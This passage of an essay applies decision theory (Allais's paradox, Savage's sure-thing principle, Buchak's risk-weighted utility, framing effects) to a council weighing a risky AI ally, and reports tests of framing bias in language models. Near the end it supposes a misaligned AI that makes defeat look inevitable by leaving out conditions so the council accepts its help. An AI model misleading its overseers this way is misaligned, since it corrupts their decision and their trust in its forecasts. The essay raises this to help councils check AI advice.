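Another pair of groups could read that the AI poses "a serious risk" instead of a 40% risk. Since people interpret such phrases differently, the researchers would also have to ask participants what probability they think the phrase means. Someone who takes it to mean 20% has a good reason to accept the AI's help even without a certainty effect.

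Losing 100 of 200 towns falls short of extinction, so an aversion to losing everything doesn't affect the results. For the same reason, the results might not apply to a council that fears the end of everyone. In a second version, the AI might destroy all 200 towns, with the probability halved to keep expected losses equal. This would show whether the prospect of total loss outweighs the desire to avoid certain defeat. Politicians and officers should also take part, since in earlier experiments politicians have sometimes been less willing than students to gamble on losses.

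## Whether the effect is an error, and how to present the choice fairly

Even if such an experiment found that certainty pushes people towards the AI, it would not show that they are wrong to be influenced by it. Economists and philosophers have disagreed about this since May 1952, when Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices at a conference in Paris. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage's answers contradicted an axiom of the theory he had come to present. Savage later decided that he had made a mistake, but Allais thought the answers were reasonable.

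### Savage's argument for consistency

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, describes a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting to find out. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Like the independence axiom, it implies that an event in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them.

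Savage laid out Allais's lotteries on 100 numbered tickets, as in the table given earlier, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He saw that both pairs came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance at $2.5 million. He would not make that trade, so he kept the sure prize in one pair and switched to the safer option in the other, writing that he had "corrected an error".

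He admitted that his old answer still attracted him. He compared himself to a man buying a car who orders a $93.85 radio because it hardly changes the total, and then realises he would never pay that much to add one to a car he already owned.

By the same reasoning, the faction's council should give the same answer whether the enemy is certain to attack or has an even chance of going home.

Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, reports an objection by the economist Ole Hagen to using the ticket table as a reply to Allais. Hagen pointed out that Allais stated only probabilities, which don't determine which tickets win. If the $2.5 million in the second pair goes to tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, the two pairs no longer match on the first eleven tickets. The objection has less force for the faction because its options share a real event. Whether the enemy goes home or attacks doesn't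 depend on what the council decides about the AI.

### Allais's defence of security

Mongin argues that Allais meant his choice problems as an argument about how a rational person may behave, though later economists mostly used them as evidence of how people do behave. Hardly anyone at the Paris conference defended expected utility as a description of real people, so showing that people violated it would have achieved little.

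Allais required only that a rational person rank options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never pick an option that is plainly worse at every level of prize. Someone who takes the sure 100 million francs in one choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the next meets all three requirements.

He gave two reasons for choosing that way. A very prudent person may value the guarantee of a large sum, and can reasonably be bolder when neither option offers a guarantee. He also thought people should judge the chances in a lottery together, because the value of an 11% chance of 100 million depends on whether the other 89% pays 100 million or nothing. This contradicts Savage's central premise, which is that tickets paying the same in both options shouldn't affect the choice.

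Another speaker at the conference, the engineer Georges Morlat, had an example closer to the council's fears. In one choice, the cautious option has a 1% chance of the guillotine and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs, while the bold option has a 2% chance of the guillotine and a 50% chance of a million francs. Any remaining probability pays 1,000 francs. The other choice has the same prizes, but the chances of the guillotine are 49% and 50%. Morlat found that many people were cautious in the first case and bold in the second. Expected utility requires the same answer in both, since the extra risk and the extra prize are the same.

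A council might likewise refuse to add one percentage point of extinction risk to a safe world but accept it in a world that is already likely to end. The extra point adds the same number of expected deaths in both cases, though it is easy to sympathise with the council. Mongin concludes that Allais's reasons, taken by themselves, show that his choices need not be irrational. They don't show that a rational person must give certainty extra weight.

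### Regret as a reason

Some philosophers accept Allais's choices and keep expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than winning nothing in a lottery that promised little, because the person will regret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the refinement strategy. Once the outcome is described as "nothing, and regret", Allais's choices no longer contradict the theory.

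The council would regret a catastrophe more if the alternative had been certain survival under occupation, and that regret makes the catastrophe worse. If regret adds 10 to a loss of 100, the highest q at which the council should accept the AI, with D = 50, falls from 50% to 50/110, or about 45%. The council could then refuse the AI at q = 47% when defeat is sure, and accept it at the same q when war may never come, without violating expected utility.

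But an AI catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to feel regret. The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson avoid this problem by allowing a person to care about what would have happened otherwise. The council can then think it worse to destroy a country that would certainly have survived than one that might have perished anyway.

If the council may count "defeat, after the general called it certain" as a separate outcome, and may draw such distinctions without limit, no pattern of answers is inconsistent and the theory can no longer guide the choice. Regret is a better reason if the council names it before seeing the figures and would still care about it after hearing the same choice described another way.

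### Whether the arguments change minds

Savage thought people would abandon Allais's answers once they understood the principle. Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested this by giving 29 people a version of the problem, then a written argument against whichever position they had taken, and then the same choices again. Afterwards, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais predicted. In a second experiment, people rated the two arguments before choosing, and their ratings favored one position while their choices favored the other.

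Those choices were imaginary and the groups were small. In 2023, researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a repeat of the first experiment with 147 people, and paid real money for one of their choices. Before reading any argument, 59% followed the sure-thing principle, and the others broke it in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, almost the same share broke it, but 50 people now made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones.

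Of the 60 people who had broken the principle and read Savage's case for it, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it and read Allais's case, 31 switched to his choices. The researchers concluded that violating the principle can be reasonable. But part of the shift towards Allais's choices came from the study's design, because nobody read an argument for the reverse of his pattern, and most people who had shown that reverse pattern gave it up.

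Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for Savage by first asking people which general rules they wanted their choices to obey. 83% selected the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of these people then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and the rest left the conflict unresolved.

People seem to like the principle in the abstract and then doubt it when following it means giving up a sure prize. In an experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979), 19 people even agreed slightly more, on average, with a rule about preferring certainty than with rules taken from expected utility. These results suggest that if the faction's adviser presents only one side, roughly a third to a half of the council members who disagree with it will be persuaded, which is a good reason to present both.

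### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak has turned Allais's defence into a complete theory of rational choice. Under her risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement and r is a function expressing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its value, so the person cares more about how badly things could go.

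Let catastrophe score 0, defeat 50 and survival 100, which is the stake ratio of 0.5 used before. With r(p) = p², the options score:

Refuse: 50

Accept: 0 + (1 − q)² × 100

The council accepts if (1 − q)² is greater than 0.5, which means that q must be below 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. For any stake ratio, the rule is:

accept if q < 1 − √(1 − D/C)

At a stake ratio of 0.1 the threshold is about 5%, half of what expected value allows.

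Prospect theory predicts that a council facing sure defeat will accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 64%, so it would take a 40% risk. The prudence that Allais defended would lead it to refuse. His argument therefore doesn't justify gambling on the AI because a sure loss feels unbearable.

Buchak's theory allows some people to gamble. With r(p) = √p, which describes someone drawn to risk, the threshold is 75%. But the council has to apply this attitude to all its choices, including choices between gains, where most people are cautious.

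The prudent council's threshold also changes when defeat is no longer certain:

| Situation (stake ratio 0.5) | Threshold by expected value | Threshold with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat is certain without the AI | 50% | 29% |
| Defeat is 85% likely | 42.5% | 28% |
| War has a one-in-four chance, and both dangers arise only if it comes | 50% | 46% |

A 15% chance of escaping defeat hardly matters to this council, because r gives it a weight of about 2%. If the war itself is made unlikely, the council becomes much more willing to accept the AI, because it no longer has a guaranteed outcome to protect. The 1992 formulas instead predict that it will become less willing.

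This can lead the prudent council to reverse its own plan. At q = 40%, while war is only a one-in-four chance, planning to call on the AI scores 81 and planning to refuse it scores 78. If war comes, accepting scores 36 and refusing scores 50. The council might pay to arrange the AI's help in peacetime and then pay again to cancel it, ending up worse off than if it had refused from the start.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* gives her reply, that only a naive chooser, who always takes whichever next step looks best, falls into this trap. A sophisticated council would foresee its change of mind and never pay for the arrangement. A resolute council would make the plan and keep to it, even though refusing looked better once the war began.

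The sophisticated council gives up the plan it prefers, and the resolute one hands its army to the AI at the moment when it would rather not. A council that maximizes expected utility avoids both problems because its preference doesn't change when war breaks out. But in *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences and that the alternatives have failings of their own.

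### Changing the answer with the wording

The council faces two separate charges. The first is that it gives certain defeat more weight than its probability warrants, and Allais and Buchak offer a serious defence against this charge. The second is that it decides the same choice differently when an adviser describes it differently.

Allais's and Buchak's arguments don't justify letting the starting point change the choice. Buchak's formula orders outcomes from worst to best without using a starting point, so the prudent council's threshold is 29% whether the briefing is written in terms of towns lost or towns saved. Under the 1992 formulas, the threshold ranges from 21% to 64% depending on the starting point, and no single attitude to risk produces all of those thresholds.

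The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have offered a partial defence. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because a speaker's choice between them depends on what the speaker knows. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago. An engineer who says "25% catastrophic" rather than "75% safe" is probably worried, and the council can sensibly take that into account.

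Listeners may also interpret a number differently than the speaker intended, as when a council told that "we will lose 40 towns" takes this to mean at least 40. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect of wording in the disease problem largely disappeared after he accounted for how people interpreted the numbers.

This defence applies only to a council that has heard just one description. Once the engineer has given both, the council can't learn anything from the choice of words, and if its answer still depends on which description it heard last, it is making a mistake by almost any standard. The defence is also weaker when the speaker wants a particular decision, because the wording then reflects what the speaker wants as well as what they know.

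An inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which one to correct. A council that accepts the AI at q = 60% when defeat is certain, but refuses it when both dangers are halved, could restore consistency by changing either choice. Savage kept the sure prize and changed his other choice, but giving up the sure prize and keeping the other choice would also have satisfied the principle.

Dietrich and colleagues argue that this limits what outsiders may do. Savage found an error by his own reasoning and by his own standards. His example doesn't support the assumption behind policies that steer people away from "errors", which is that people have underlying true preferences that an expert can identify and act on. An adviser who quietly adjusts the engineer's 30% to offset the council's supposed bias replaces the council's judgement with the adviser's own.

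### A fairer briefing

An adviser can still make it harder for wording to decide the matter. Four steps follow from the arguments and calculations so far:

1. State both risks in the same form. The general and the engineer each give a number of chances out of a hundred, and each describes the good outcome as well as the bad one.
2. Ask what each figure depends on. "We will lose" may assume an attack, no settlement and no ally, while the engineer's figure may assume that the AI's aims stay the same as its power grows.
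3. Work out the threshold from two starting points, the country before the war and the country after defeat.
4. Compare those thresholds with q and with the expected-value threshold.

For example, the defeat the general calls certain might turn out to be 85% likely, and the engineer might put the risk of catastrophe at 35%. If the loss from defeat is D = 50 and the loss from catastrophe is C = 100, the expected loss is 42.5 from refusing the AI's help and 35 from accepting it.

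| Rule | Threshold | Decision at q = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 42.5% | Accept |
| 1992 formulas, starting from the pre-war country | 40% | Accept |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | 28% | Refuse |
| 1992 formulas, starting from defeat | 13% | Refuse |

If q were 10%, every rule here would favour accepting, and at 50% every rule would favour refusing, so the wording would matter little in either case. At 35% the answer depends on how cautious the council wants to be and on whether it already regards the country as lost. These are questions about values, which the council can debate openly instead of leaving them to the general's choice of words.

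The calculation is only as reliable as the stake ratio. Asking members at what q they would find the two options equally good can lead them to treat defeat as the starting point. The adviser should therefore ask the question in several ways and repeat the calculation if the answers differ.

Trials of similar remedies have had mixed results. MacCrimmon (1968) interviewed business people about their choices, and many moved towards the independence axiom. But an interviewer who explains an argument may also be recommending it, so Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Moskowitz (1974) compared visual presentations of the same problems and let participants discuss them freely. Participants moved towards expected utility, though a substantial minority kept to Allais's choices.

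The data of Blavatskyy and colleagues better support using chances out of a hundred and describing a problem in stages. But describing the council's problem in stages could bring back pseudocertainty, so the briefing should also give the overall probabilities.

These trials mostly dealt with Allais's kind of inconsistency, so they don't show whether working from two starting points would make a council's choices more consistent when it sees only losses ahead. Members who hear four thresholds may also pick the one that suits the decision they had already made. Asking them to write down D, C and their attitude to risk before anyone mentions q would make that harder.

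### Who supplied the certainty

The council should also find out where the claim that defeat is certain came from. A general may use it to obtain resources or avoid blame for a later defeat. The enemy also gains from it, because a faction that believes it has lost may surrender. By the 1992 formulas, though, the same belief makes the faction more willing to turn to a dangerous ally.

The most troubling case is when the AI offering help also supplied the forecast. A misaligned AI that wants the faction to accept gains from making defeat look inevitable, and it could do this without lying by leaving out the conditions on which defeat depends. The council needs a forecast from someone who gains nothing if it accepts.

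A loyal AI adviser could also mislead the council if it responds to wording the way people do. Payne tested five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered three options with the same expected value: a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. One version presented the situation as a threat and the other as an opportunity, and each model answered each version 25 times.

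In a naval crisis, the models chose the sure option, a negotiated settlement, 55% of the time when the briefing described an opportunity and 24% when it described a threat. In a border dispute, the figures were 68% and 25%. With the threat wording, the models mostly moved to the middle option and almost never to full escalation. The effect was strongest in the two versions of Claude. But in a dispute over trade routes, the threat wording made the models slightly more likely to negotiate.

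Payne describes the effects as far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones, but the largest effect came from a sports match. The models ordered an all-out attack 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind and 1% of the time when the scores were level. This is partly reasonable, since a team that far behind with two minutes left gains little from half a point. The military scenarios are a better test because the position on the ground is nearly the same under both wordings, though the threat wording makes losing the territory sound more permanent. None of the scenarios offered a choice between a sure loss and a larger one, which is the choice the faction faces.

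When Payne reduced the problem to mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 called the options equal in 396 of 400 answers, whichever way the problem was worded. Payne concluded that the bias comes from language. But the problems specified a linear value function, so indifference was the only correct answer. The result shows that the models could follow an expected-value rule when told to, but not what they would do with plain numbers and no rule. When Payne made them choose, they took the sure option every time.

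Calculating expected values didn't stop the wording from affecting the models either. In the military scenarios, o3 did so about 85% of the time and still took more risk when the briefing described a threat. Even if an AI adviser shows the council correct calculations, the wording may have determined its recommendation.

The council can't correct for this by assuming that the adviser thinks like an average person. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted the theory to language models' choices between numerical lotteries and found that it described some models poorly. It fitted larger models better, but their loss aversion was unstable, with some more sensitive to losses and others to gains. Newer models may differ.

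Testing the adviser directly is simpler. The council's staff can give it the same briefing in separate sessions, once describing what the country would lose and once what it would keep, then repeat both with "certain" replaced by "85% likely". If its recommendation changes between the first two, the wording is responsible. If it changes between "certain" and "85% likely", the staff can check whether the change is larger than the lower probability justifies.
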